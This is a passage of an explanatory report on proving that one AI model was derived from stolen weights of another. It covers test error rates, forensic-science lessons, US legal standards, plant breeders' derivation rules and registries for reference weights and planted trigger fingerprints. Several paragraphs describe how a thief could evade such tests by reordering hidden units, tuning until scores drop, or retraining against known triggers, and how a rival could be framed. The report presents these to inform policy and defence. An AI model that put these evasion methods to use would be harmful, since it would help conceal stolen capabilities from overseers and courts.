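Shang and colleagues measured how well the scores separated true claims from false ones using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC was 0.999 and 0.952 for two types of image classifier, 0.990 for image generators and 0.977 for models based on Llama 3. Two older methods did much worse. Neural Phylogeny, which compares only weights, recognised 65% of true claims and accepted 22% of false ones. Neural Lineage accepted 10% of false claims in one model family and 18% in another, although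 the researchers had to run it without the fine-tuning data it was designed to use.

The paper says that lineage tools can provide "conclusive evidence" of inheritance, but its error rates are too high for a single result to be conclusive. In a separate experiment on detecting derivatives, the method caught 97% of those in the Llama 3.1 family, with a false positive rate of 2%. If one suspect in 100 were a derivative, about 33% of positive results would be correct. The language-model samples were also small, with 27 Llama and 51 Qwen models. The researchers did not have Llama's starting weights, so they used the released model instead.

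The greater difficulty in a case like Harbour's is that the method learns from known pairs. Calder-1 was never released, so it may have no known descendants. Shang and colleagues suggest reusing a threshold from a family with a similar design, but scores varied between families.

### What forensic science learned

Courts have made similar mistakes with other kinds of expert evidence. At the English trial of Sally Clark in 1999, an expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at one in 73 million, and the jury convicted her of murdering her two sons. The witness got the figure by squaring the chance of one death, which wrongly assumed that the two deaths were independent. The jury could also have mistaken the chance of two deaths if Clark was innocent for the chance that she was innocent given two deaths, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. Two murders in one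 family are also very rare, so the jury needed to compare how likely each explanation was. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, after undisclosed medical evidence came to light.

An accuser who multiplies p-values from 48 layers of a model can overstate the evidence unless the layers are independent. Another error is to say "there is a one in a million chance that the accused is innocent" when one in a million is the probability of finding evidence at least this strong if the accused is innocent.

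A likelihood ratio also depends on which innocent explanation the examiner considers. Suppose a score above 0.95 turns up in 90% of derivatives, 0.01% of unrelated models and 80% of siblings. For Harbour, such a score would give

LR against an unrelated model = 0.90 / 0.0001 = 9,000

LR against a sibling = 0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.1

The same score is overwhelming evidence that Harbour is related to Calder-1, but almost no evidence that it is a derivative rather than a sibling. The difference comes from the comparison group, which forensic scientists call the reference population. Harbour's makers should be able to propose a reference population, since they know best which lawful sources they used.

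Using the same evidence to find a suspect and then to test him can also lead to a false accusation. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint found after the Madrid train bombings and matched it to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Spanish police later matched the print to another man, and the FBI apologised. A search through millions of prints is likely to find one that is unusually similar by chance. If Calder finds Harbour by ranking thousands of chatbots by their resemblance to Calder-1, that resemblance can't count as fresh evidence. Calder needs a different test, or at least a new set of prompts and a threshold that allows for the size of the search.

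In 2011 an FBI-sponsored study gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose true source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people and missed 7.5% of true matches, though their profession had long told courts that its method was practically free of error. Lineage testing needs similar validation studies that use models as large as the controlled ones and include sibling models. It also needs developers to try to defeat the test, since an accused firm may have done so.

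Examiners also need protection from their own expectations. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their conclusions. A laboratory could avoid this bias by testing Harbour among 20 models identified only by code numbers, including known derivatives of Calder-1, known siblings of Calder-1 and unrelated models. It would report on all 20 before learning which was Harbour. If it confused the known siblings with the known derivatives, nobody should rely on its finding about Harbour.

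### Getting a test into court

American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rules have made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the method and its application are more likely than not reliable.

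The independence test would do well on error rates. Peer review is also achievable, and Shang and colleagues published their method at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. The remaining factors are harder to satisfy. Laboratories have no standard protocol for choosing control models or deciding when to declare a result inconclusive, and a method published in August 2026 could hardly be generally accepted by December. A judge might admit the result but limit what the expert may say, as some American judges have done with specialists who match bullets to guns.

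Daubert applies in court, but a government can penalize or restrict a company without going to court. Administrative judges who hear export-penalty cases do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence, and officials can put a company on a restricted list without holding a hearing.

### From reasonable cause to reasonable doubt

The evidence needed against Harbour's makers depends on what the government wants to do to them.

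| Measure | Standard of proof | Who decides | Would a strong lineage finding be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a company to the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts | Committee of officials | Probably, if the officials believe that the copying threatens US interests |
| Searching premises | Probable cause | Judge | Perhaps, with evidence that a crime took place |
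| Civil penalty for an unlicensed export | More likely than not | Administrative judge | No, since it does not show who made the transfer |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Jury | No, since the government must also prove a wilful violation |

The only standard with an official probability is the civil one, "more likely than not", which means more than 50%. A match from the 1% test in the opening example would fall just short of that, while a match from the 0.1% test would meet it at 91%. Prosecutors couldn't rely on 91%, because it leaves about one chance in 11 that the model is unrelated, and they would also have to show who took the weights.

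The Entity List has the lowest standard of the four. The government may list a company that has been involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or that poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Commerce set out this standard in the Federal Register (2008) and added that the activities need not involve export-controlled items. It could therefore list Harbour's makers for using stolen weights even though the Diffusion Rule is not in force.

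A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a vote within 30 days of a proposal unless the members unanimously postpone it. Adding a company takes a majority, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. The published reasons are brief. The Bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entries that September and explained four of them as companies that posed a risk of circumventing controls and diverting goods to listed parties.

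A listed company is unlikely to overturn the decision in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company disputed the finding of forced labour that had put it on the list. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that such a company must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. It quoted an earlier description of this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed. A false positive would be an error of fact, which usually would not meet that test.

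### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

Defense Department lists have faced closer review. In January 2021 the department named the phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The department's reasons became public only in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They were in a two-page memo that misquoted the statute and relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and an award its chief executive had received as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

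The judge accepted that national security cases call for extra deference to the government. He also applied an undemanding standard, "substantial evidence", which requires only what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The memo still failed to meet it. Xiaomi's main competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI features, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the leaders of an infant-formula company and the maker of a chili sauce. Both facts about Xiaomi were about as common among innocent companies as among guilty ones, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1.

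An accusation against Harbour could have the same flaw. Its makers might use the same architecture as Calder, employ a former Calder engineer and have released their model soon after the leak. Many honest companies would fit that description, so a memo listing these facts would look like evidence only to readers who didn't know how common they are.

The judge blocked the designation on 12 March, three days before the restrictions were due to start. By mid-February Xiaomi's share price had fallen by 9.5%, which cut its market value by about $10 billion. A European customer later cancelled a planned partnership. Xiaomi could not recover such losses from the government, which is immune from such claims. In May the government agreed to end the designation, and the court vacated it.

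Two rulings from August 2026 on a successor to that list show what the courts now expect. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a finding that the drone maker DJI received Chinese state assistance. The finding relied largely on a news article about the benefits of an official status that DJI held. But the department had blacked out its entire explanation for another finding, that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The appeals court held that the lower court could not supply its own reasons for that second finding and sent the issue back to the lower court, which may examine the classified version.

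In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the department should have shown Hesai, a laser sensor maker, the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The department argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments, but the court found that the department had not explained how this would happen in Hesai's case. An agency might make this argument more successfully about a suspected model, since a forewarned developer could reorder the hidden units or replace the files overnight. The agency could also secure a copy of the model before giving notice.

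The ruling may not help companies on the Entity List. Hesai won because its listing both damaged its reputation and excluded it from certain government contracts, whereas the Entity List mainly cuts companies off from American goods. A foreign developer with no presence in the United States may also be unable to claim American constitutional rights.

### What a laboratory should report

A lineage finding that could survive this kind of scrutiny needs more than a score. A laboratory's report on Harbour should contain:

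- the exact claim, such as "Harbour derives from Calder-1", and the innocent explanations that the laboratory tested it against, including public ancestors and siblings;
- the hashes, dates and sources of the files, and whether the laboratory had the weights or only outputs;
- the method, control models and threshold, with proof that the laboratory fixed them before testing Harbour;
- the number and type of models in the validation study, the errors it found, and the highest false positive rate consistent with them;
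- a likelihood ratio for each innocent explanation, and an account of how far the results change with different control models;
- every test the laboratory ran on Harbour, including those that found nothing;
- who paid for the work, what the examiners knew about the case, and whether a second laboratory got the same result without seeing the first one's;
- what the test leaves open, such as which model came first, who copied the weights and when.

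The conclusion might then read: "This score is about 9,000 times as likely if Harbour derives from Calder-1 as it would be if the models were unrelated, but only 1.1 times as likely as it would be if both derived from the same public model." A minister can understand that, and it would stop an agency from treating a model that merely shares a public ancestor as a stolen copy. The laboratory should also be free to call a result inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to give no verdict in some difficult cases, such as quantized copies.

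Security officials could object that they can't wait for all this, because their job is to prevent harm and a firm that has stolen weights can use them from the first day. Companies under suspicion also change identity. The Bureau listed Tenco Technology in 2019 over electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

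The objection is right that an agency may reasonably act on evidence that would lose in court. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, acting does less expected harm than waiting when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the harm of restricting an innocent company and C_miss is the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. If the second is nine times the first, the agency should act at anything above 10%, and even the 49% from the opening example is enough. But the agency can use this rule only if it has a fair estimate of p, so a low threshold for action is no reason to leave out the error rate. The threshold also depends on the measure. Asking Harbour's makers for training logs does an innocent company little harm, and a listing like Xiaomi's can do a great deal.

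Officials can use secret intelligence without putting it in the laboratory's report. An intercepted message about a sale of weights raises the prior odds, which officials then multiply by the laboratory's likelihood ratio. The examiners do better work if they don't know about the message. The report also doesn't have to take long. If the weights are available, comparing them takes little time relative to a 30-day voting period, and the laboratory can do most of the validation before any case arises.

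An Entity List entry has no expiry date, and a single department's vote can keep a company on the list after better tests have cleared it. The Commerce Department already has a tool that suits uncertain evidence, the temporary denial order. It can cut a company off from American exports without a prior hearing, but it expires after 180 days unless officials justify renewing it. If officials add a company to the Entity List based on a lineage finding, they could set a similar time limit and require a second laboratory to confirm the result before the limit expires.

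## What do plant breeders' rules on derived varieties teach?

An international treaty defined derived plant varieties in 1991, and seed companies later agreed, for several crops, how similar two varieties' DNA must be before the breeder of the accused variety has to explain its origin. Breeders' experience suggests that a similarity score works better as a reason to ask for records than as proof of copying.

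### The gap that the 1991 treaty closed

The International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV) administers the treaty under which its members give breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. Breeding always starts from existing plants, so the treaty has always let anyone use a protected variety to breed another without asking its owner. Before 1991, they could also sell the result without the owner's permission. *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* (Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek, 2020) explains that a grower who noticed a mutant of a different colour among another breeder's flowers could register it as his own variety. The original breeder, who might have spent up to 20 years on crossing and selection, got nothing. Genetic engineering made breeders more anxious, because a company could add one gene to a conventional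 variety and owe its breeder nothing.

The 1991 revision still lets anyone breed from a protected variety, but it restricts what they can sell. Article 14(5), reproduced in UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), treats a variety as "essentially derived" from an initial variety if it meets three conditions:

- it derives predominantly from the initial variety, directly or through another derived variety, and retains the essential characteristics that result from the initial variety's genes;
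- it is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety;
- it conforms to the initial variety in those essential characteristics, except for differences that the act of derivation caused.

The article's examples include mutants, genetic engineering and backcrossing, in which a breeder repeatedly crosses the offspring with the same parent.

The breeder of a derived variety can still register it, but needs the initial breeder's permission to produce, sell or export it. Suppose Anna breeds a rose, Ben derives a second rose from it, and Carla derives a third from Ben's. Carla needs Anna's permission but not Ben's, because the treaty gives this control only to the breeder at the start of the chain. Anna's claim applies only while her own right lasts, and only in countries where she holds one. She also has to find and pursue infringements herself, since the treaty gives plant variety offices no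 role in deciding which varieties are derived.

### What "predominantly derived" means

The treaty does not define "predominantly", so UPOV has tried to explain it in notes issued in 2009, 2017 and 2023. According to Krieger and colleagues, the 2017 notes ruled out predominant derivation if a variety had lost the essential characteristics of the initial one. On that reading, a red mutant of a white rose might escape the rule, because colour is probably essential to a rose. Krieger and colleagues object that colour mutants were one of the main reasons for the rule. (Krieger works for CIOPORA, an association of breeders who would benefit from a broader reading.)

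The 2023 notes put more weight on genes. To count as predominantly derived, a variety must retain almost the whole genome of the initial variety, and a variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, always counts. The notes set no limit on the number of differences, which may include differences in essential characteristics. The Dutch plant variety board (Raad voor plantenrassen) says in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that the change broadens the initial breeder's protection and follows four years of debate.

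UPOV also warns that close similarity does not prove derivation. Sister varieties from the same cross can be very alike although neither came from the other, and so can varieties from breeders who independently selected for the same traits within a common pool of plants. Language models trained on shared data can likewise be similar without one being derived from the other.

UPOV's notes do not bind courts, and a variety can descend entirely from another and still fall outside the rule. In the Patents Court's *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), the owner of the Nadorcott mandarin sued a British supermarket for selling Tang Gold, which the University of California had made by irradiating Nadorcott buds to get seedless fruit. The supermarket ultimately did not dispute the descent, but the judge still held that Tang Gold was not essentially derived (Bosse, 2026,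 *'Tang Gold' is not essentially derived from 'Nadorcott' plant variety*). According to HGF's *Rare UK plant variety rights ruling provides guidance*, he considered whether the differences in seeds and pollen concerned essential characteristics, and found that mandarin buyers value fruit with few or no seeds.

### How genetic distance became evidence

Breeders keep their breeding notes secret, and a plant's appearance is a poor guide to its ancestry. *Essential Derivation in Lettuce* (Le Buanec, Bruins and colleagues, 2003) found a correlation of only 0.20 between how similar lettuces were in DNA and how similar they were in appearance. The International Seed Federation (ISF), the seed companies' trade body, therefore focused on DNA.

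For lettuce, the laboratory cuts up the DNA, copies selected fragments and sorts them by length, which gives a pattern of bands. Each band is either present or absent in a variety. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of bands that two varieties share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = a / (a + b + c)

where a counts the shared bands, b those found only in the first variety and c those found only in the second. If two lettuces share 190 bands, and there are 6 only in the first and 4 only in the second, then

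J = 190 / (190 + 6 + 4) = 0.95

This is just below ISF's lettuce threshold of 0.96. But ISF's protocol, reproduced in UPOV's *Article 14(5) of the 1991 Act* (2007), gives a margin of error of about 0.014 either way for close pairs, so the true value could be above or below the threshold.

The score also depends on which bands the laboratory counts. If 100 of the 190 shared bands occur in every lettuce and a second laboratory leaves them out, it gets 90/100 = 0.90 from the same plants. ISF's protocol prevents this by requiring laboratories to count every band. It also specifies the chemistry and the number of plants.

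### Thresholds crop by crop

| Crop | Measure | Level that raises the question | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perennial ryegrass | Squared Euclidean distance | 7 or lower | 2002 |
| Lettuce | Jaccard similarity | Above 0.96 | 2004 |
| Oilseed rape | Dice coefficient | Above 0.85 | 2007 |
| Cotton | Share of parentage | 87.5% or more, or at least two backcrosses | 2007 |
| Maize | Similarity based on Rogers' distance | 82%, then 91% | 2007, 2014 |

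These figures are not on a common scale. The Dice coefficient, 2a / (2a + b + c), counts shared bands twice, so a Dice value of 0.85 equals a Jaccard value of only 0.74. Cotton has no DNA threshold because individual cotton varieties are too genetically mixed. ISF used family history instead. The first cross gives a plant half its genes from the initial variety, and each backcross halves the remainder, so two backcrosses give

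1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

Ideally, a threshold would be based on many pairs of varieties with known pedigrees, some derived and some not. The lettuce group had few such pairs, so it took 83 commercial varieties of three types, ranked all the pairs within each type by similarity, and looked for a threshold near the top 5%. Then it checked whether breeders could explain why the pairs above the threshold were so alike.

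Some companies volunteered pedigrees for the closest pairs. Le Buanec and colleagues report that none of these varieties was essentially derived. They were sister lines from the same cross, and one pair scored 0.9985. The threshold therefore identifies close relatives, including some that are not essentially derived.

The 0.96 threshold caused few problems between competitors in greenhouse lettuce. In the study's figures, 20 of the 595 pairs were above 0.96, but only two of those pairs came from different companies. Iceberg lettuce was much less varied. At least 39 of its 351 pairs exceeded 0.96, and 31 of them involved different companies. The working group initially made no proposal for iceberg, where the top-5% method gave a threshold of about 0.986. ISF later applied 0.96 to iceberg anyway, arguing that its breeders should meet the standard of diversity found in the other types. This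 policy choice exposed more iceberg breeders to questions.

The maize threshold shows why a score has no meaning without its test. In 2007 a similarity of 82% raised the question of derivation, and 90% was a strong indication of it. When laboratories moved to a newer kind of DNA marker, ISF (2014) reports, the same plants looked more alike. Researchers ran both kinds of marker on 58 inbred lines and 34 pairs of closely related company lines, and converted the thresholds to 91% and 95%. ISF (2013) gives the slope between the two scales as 0.5, so roughly

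new similarity = 50% + (old similarity / 2)

Two lines at 70% on the old scale would score about 85% on the new one. Without the conversion, they would have crossed the 82% threshold even though the plants had not changed. ISF advised keeping a set of lines in long-term storage so that laboratories could repeat the exercise with future tests.

### Who has to prove what

Normally the owner of the initial variety has to prove derivation. ISF supports shifting the burden of proof to the accused breeder once the owner shows strong similarity, since the accused breeder has the notes that could settle the question. For maize, similarity above 91% shifts the burden. For lettuce, similarity above 0.96 first obliges the two breeders to seek a settlement, and if they fail, the arbitrators may shift the burden. Euroseeds (2024), the European trade association, also supports shifting the burden at a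 threshold set for each species, but warns that too low a threshold would make derivation too easy to establish.

Maize breeders in the United States and France divide the genetic similarity scale into zones. In the green zone, below 82% on the old scale, ISF sees no evidence of predominant derivation. In the orange zone, from 82% to 89%, the accused breeder has to explain the similarity, and other evidence, such as breeding records, counts. In the red zone, from 90%, the presumption against the breeder is stronger.

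Under ISF's arbitration rules, the accuser submits measurements of the plants and their DNA. The accused then has 30 days to reply that the initial variety is itself a derivative, which would defeat the claim, and up to a year to support this with data. If the similarity exceeds the agreed threshold, the accused must show that their variety does not derive predominantly from the initial one. If no threshold exists and the parties can't agree on one, the tribunal decides who has to prove what.

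The tribunal can order an independent laboratory to test official seed samples from the authorities, so that neither side chooses what to test. It can demand breeding histories, keep trade secrets from the other party, and hear one side alone if confidentiality requires it. It normally awards damages for no more than the five years before the application. Either side can appeal, and the winner can ask a court in the loser's country to enforce the award. An accused breeder can also bring a case to clear their name.

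The rules apply only to parties who have agreed to them, and they have seen little recent use. In October 2024, *Update from ISF on implementation of the EDV concept* (Csörgő, 2024) reported no disputes in formal proceedings since UPOV's 2023 notes, and at least one case under discussion between breeders. Krieger and colleagues think that breeders have become more careful, and that they avoid court because the law is complex and ambiguous. If so, the small number of cases is only weak evidence that the rules work.

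### The gypsophila cases

The best-known case testing genetic evidence concerned gypsophila, the small white flower that florists use to fill out bouquets. The breeder Danziger owned a variety called Dangypmini, sold as Million Stars, and accused Astée Flowers of deriving Blancanieves from it by multiplying the plant's chromosomes. *Essentially Derived Varieties* (Overdijk, 2013), a Dutch lawyer's account of the litigation, reports that Danziger's DNA tests gave Jaccard similarities of 0.944 and 0.937, while Astée's test, using the same type of marker, gave 0.822.

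Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. If each laboratory had scored about 230 independent bands, the standard error of the difference would have been

√(0.944 × 0.056/230 + 0.822 × 0.178/230) ≈ 0.03

and the gap of 0.122 is about four times that. The laboratories probably examined different fragments or scored them differently. The seed trade had no agreed gypsophila protocol to show which result to trust.

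In December 2009 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled against Danziger. It considered this type of marker "open to objections" and 230 to 260 markers too few. It said a reliable comparison needed markers that can take several forms and that sample the whole genome representatively. The court also held that a derived variety may differ in only one or a few inheritable characteristics. Official tests had found 17 differences between the plants, including nine in structure and flowers. Danziger would therefore have had trouble even with better DNA evidence.

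The limit of a few differences is open to criticism. Krieger and colleagues point out that multiplying a plant's chromosomes tends to enlarge all its organs, so a single act can change many traits at once. UPOV's 2023 notes also reject a fixed limit.

Danziger had done better in 2007 against a different gypsophila, Bambino. Danziger's test gave a lower similarity, 0.91, but a judge in preliminary proceedings found that Bambino probably derived from Million Stars. IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation Ltd. c.s* (2007) reports that the two were much more alike than other gypsophila varieties that were not mutants. This comparison mattered because it showed how much similarity was normal for the species. The judge also disbelieved the defendant's claim that it had not used Danziger's plant.

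His other comparison, with cotton and maize, was less sound. He noted that their thresholds were below 0.90, apparently referring to ISF's figures of 87.5% for cotton and 82% for maize. Neither figure is a Jaccard similarity, and the cotton figure doesn't measure DNA.

### Applying the rules to AI models

A regulator could set a separate threshold for each family of models, as the seed trade does for each crop, but mainly for a different reason. All lettuces share ancestors, so even varieties that nobody derived from each other have much of their DNA in common, and greenhouse lettuces scored at least 0.52. Independently trained models don't share ancestors, so Calder-1's relatives are easier to tell from unrelated models than related lettuces are from other lettuces. But the regulator would still need a threshold for each family to separate derivatives of Calder-1 from its siblings, a problem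 that also arises with lettuces, where sister lines scored 0.9985.

Shifting the burden also makes sense for models, because a developer that trained its own model should have logs and checkpoints to show. But the regulator should put the burden on the firm that claims to have trained the model, not on its customers, who have no such records. Harbour's makers should also be able to argue, like an accused breeder, that Calder-1 itself derives from a public model. Unlike ISF's members, Harbour's makers would never have agreed to arbitration, so the regulator would need some other hold over them, such as control over access to its market.

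If Calder-1 has no known descendants, Calder could make some for calibration by fine-tuning, pruning and merging its model, which is much faster than breeding lettuces. Siblings are harder to produce if they need their own long training runs.

Krieger and colleagues report that maize breeders use the zones to avoid getting too close to a competitor's material. The rule is meant to have this effect, because a breeder can generally lower the similarity only by bringing in other genes, which takes growing seasons. Harbour's makers could disguise its weights in minutes by reordering the hidden units. If they knew the test, they could also run it on each new version and keep adjusting until the score fell below the threshold. A regulator should therefore calibrate its threshold on derivatives that experts have deliberately disguised. It should not copy the green zone, because a low score would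 then permit the use of stolen weights.

Maize lines have the same chromosomes, so a laboratory can compare the same locations in each. Models of different designs have no matching locations to compare. Crossing also passes on genes in predictable proportions, which is why ISF could calculate the 87.5% figure for cotton. Fine-tuning follows no such rule. On Thakur and Khoury's measure, a cut-off near the top of the scale, like the one for lettuce, would have missed the heavily retrained CodeLlama.

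Merged models resemble plants with several parents, but UPOV's rule would cover them badly. It allows only one initial variety, which must supply almost the whole genome. A merge of three models in roughly equal shares would have no initial variety, even if all three were controlled. A rule on model weights would need a much lower minimum share, applied to the combined share of all controlled parents.

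Such a rule should also leave out the treaty's test of essential characteristics. That test suits a system meant to reward breeders while leaving room for real improvements. A control on weights is meant to keep a capability from spreading, and a thief who trains a stolen model to do something new and valuable still has the capability he stole. Under the treaty's test, he could argue, as the supermarket did over Tang Gold, that descent alone is not enough.

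## Who would keep the reference copies and fingerprints?

When seed companies dispute whether one variety derives from another, the tribunal can order tests on official seed samples held by the authorities. No government has announced a similar store for AI models. If Calder accused Harbour's makers today, Calder would supply the reference model, and the judge would have to trust that the file was Calder-1 and that it existed before Harbour.

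A registry could remove that doubt by keeping a dated record of each controlled model. The contents of that record determine which tests the registry can support and how much a thief would gain by breaking in.

### What a registry could hold

| Entry | What it allows | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Recognising exact copies, and checking that a reference is the registered one | Nothing useful |
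| Intrinsic fingerprint | Only the test that uses this fingerprint | Help in disguising a copy |
| Secret triggers | Testing a chatbot from its replies, if the developer planted the triggers before the leak | A list of the behaviours to remove |
| Full weights | Any test, including future ones | The model |

Fine-tuning changes the file, so a hash can't be used to recognise Harbour, but it can be used to verify Calder-1. If Calder produces the reference model in a dispute, the judge computes its hash and compares it with the registered one. Calder could also hash each layer separately and register a hash of the whole list. It could then show a laboratory one layer and prove that the layer belongs to the registered model, while keeping the others secret.

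An intrinsic fingerprint can be much smaller than the model. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, the remainders that Thakur and Khoury compare contain 32 × 4,096² ≈ 537 million numbers, about 8% of the weights. A registry could shrink them further by multiplying each remainder by a fixed table of random numbers, which roughly preserves cosine similarities. If it keeps k numbers per layer, the error in the similarity of two unrelated models is about 1/√k, or 0.01 for 10,000 numbers. That error is small enough to distinguish CodeLlama (0.336) from unrelated models (0.0004 or less). Nobody could run a model from so few numbers, but a thief who had the random table could adjust the stolen copy until it stopped matching. If researchers later invented a better test, the registry would need the weights again to compute a new fingerprint.

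Secret triggers work through a chatbot. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, planted a code in three open models of up to 8 billion weights. The code consists of 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The researchers edited the models to switch their usual answer on about half the questions, so that the answers spell out an eight-character name followed by 16 spare characters for correcting errors. A tester can recover the name if

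2e + r ≤ 16

where e is the number of wrong characters and r the number of unreadable ones. The name would survive five wrong and six unreadable characters out of 24, for example. Hong and colleagues recovered it every time after fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization, but they assumed that the thief did not know the questions. Somebody who stole the list could train the model to answer them differently. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) recommends that a registry store the exact version of the model, the prompts and the target answers, and treat the answers as private.

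### A store of weights is a target

RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each could stop. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a state's priority targets. A registry holding several developers' controlled weights would be such a target, so it would need level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes this level as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. The standard's first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and skills that organisations must plan years in advance, so a government could not open such a registry soon after deciding to create one.

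Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their model stolen, for an expected loss of 0.1 models a year. If a registry held copies of all five and had the same 2% risk, the expected loss would double to 0.2, and a single break-in could expose all five. To add no more than a tenth to the expected loss, the registry would have to keep its own risk at or below 0.2% a year, although it would probably attract more attacks than any one developer.

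A registry does have one advantage over a developer, which is that it has no customers. RAND notes that companies usually need their models online to serve customers, which limits how far they can isolate them. A registry could keep encrypted copies on disconnected drives and might go years without opening one. RAND also points out that most uses of weights don't require free access to read them. The registry could therefore let a laboratory bring in Harbour's weights, run the comparison inside the vault and take away only the result.

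### Who should have custody?

If Calder, the developer, keeps its own reference model, there is no extra copy to steal. But proof of a leak may hurt Calder, so it has a reason to delete the file. A registered hash would reveal if Calder substituted another file, but it would not prevent Calder from deleting the original. A government that relies on developers should therefore require them to keep the reference model for a fixed period.

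A national institute would be independent of the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, so giving officials access is not new. But if an institute held the weights, its government would have a working copy of every controlled model, which foreign developers would be unlikely to accept. A foreign government accused of theft would also have little reason to trust the institute's reference copy.

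Rival states might find an international body easier to accept, but some of its staff would probably come from the countries that the controls are meant to exclude. Nuclear and chemical inspectors don't have quite this problem because, for example, a few particles of uranium on a cloth aren't enough to make a bomb. But anyone with a complete copy of a model's weights has the model, so an international body should hold only hashes and small fingerprints.

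Split custody would avoid giving any one institution the weights. Calder would encrypt Calder-1 and divide the key, s, among itself, a national institute and a court. In a method called secret sharing, Calder picks a random number a and gives holder x the share

f(x) = s + ax

If s is 5 and a is 3, the shares are 8, 11 and 14. The holders of 8 and 11 can work out that a is 3 and therefore that s is 5. Someone who has only the 8 can't tell, because every possible key fits some value of a. (Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

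Under this arrangement, the institute and the court could together decrypt the reference copy if Calder refused, but neither could do so alone. A thief couldn't decrypt the file without two shares, so several institutions could store copies in case Calder deleted its own. The weights would still be exposed on whichever computer decrypted them for a test, so that computer would need level 5 protection too. This is the best of the four options for storing the weights, while hashes and small fingerprints would go in a separate public registry.

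### How to frame a rival

The reference also has to be old enough to show which model came first. Suppose a company called Dorn wants to frame an honest rival, Lind. Dorn downloads Lind's public model, fine-tunes it slightly and presents the result as a secret model that it trained a year earlier. A weight comparison would correctly find that the two are related, but most such tests can't show which came first. *iSeal* (2025) points out that an intrinsic fingerprint isn't tied to any particular person, so anyone who has the weights can claim to own the model.

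Planted marks alone don't remove the need for reference copies. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a thief who adds his own mark to a stolen model, or works backwards from it to a fake "original". Resolving such a dispute depends on who can produce the model as it was before anyone marked it.

Dorn could also frame Lind with access only to Lind's chatbot. It could ask the chatbot 192 questions and then decide which answer to each question stands for 0 and which for 1, so that the answers spell "Dorn". Hong and colleagues calculate that an unrelated model has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³ of passing their test by chance. Dorn could quote that figure in court, but it would be meaningless because Dorn had chosen the code after seeing the answers.

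A dated commitment prevents this. Hong and colleagues set out the steps for their triggers, and they would work for weights too:

1. Before releasing Calder-1, Calder collects what it may need later, such as the weights, the trigger questions and their answers.
2. It adds a long random number, called a nonce, and computes the commitment c = H(reference ‖ nonce), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. The nonce stops others from guessing a short secret and checking the guess against c.
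3. It sends c to a timestamping service, which records the date. Nobody can work out the reference from c.
4. In a dispute, Calder gives the judge the reference and the nonce, and the judge recomputes c.
5. The judge checks that the date is earlier than Harbour's launch, and only then runs the test.

Dorn can't pass the fifth step with a code it made up after Lind's launch. To reuse an old commitment, it would have to find a different reference with the same hash, and no known method can do that for a modern hash function. Calder could also commit to the order of its training data, which would answer the objection that it might invent the order after seeing Harbour's replies.

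A foreign government might not trust Calder's timestamping service. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study on an unrelated subject, used both a commercial timestamping service and Bitcoin's public blockchain, which none of its participants controlled. At the time of its audit, 71 of its 76 Bitcoin proofs had reached the blockchain, so a developer should check that its own proof has been recorded there.

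### What a date can't prevent

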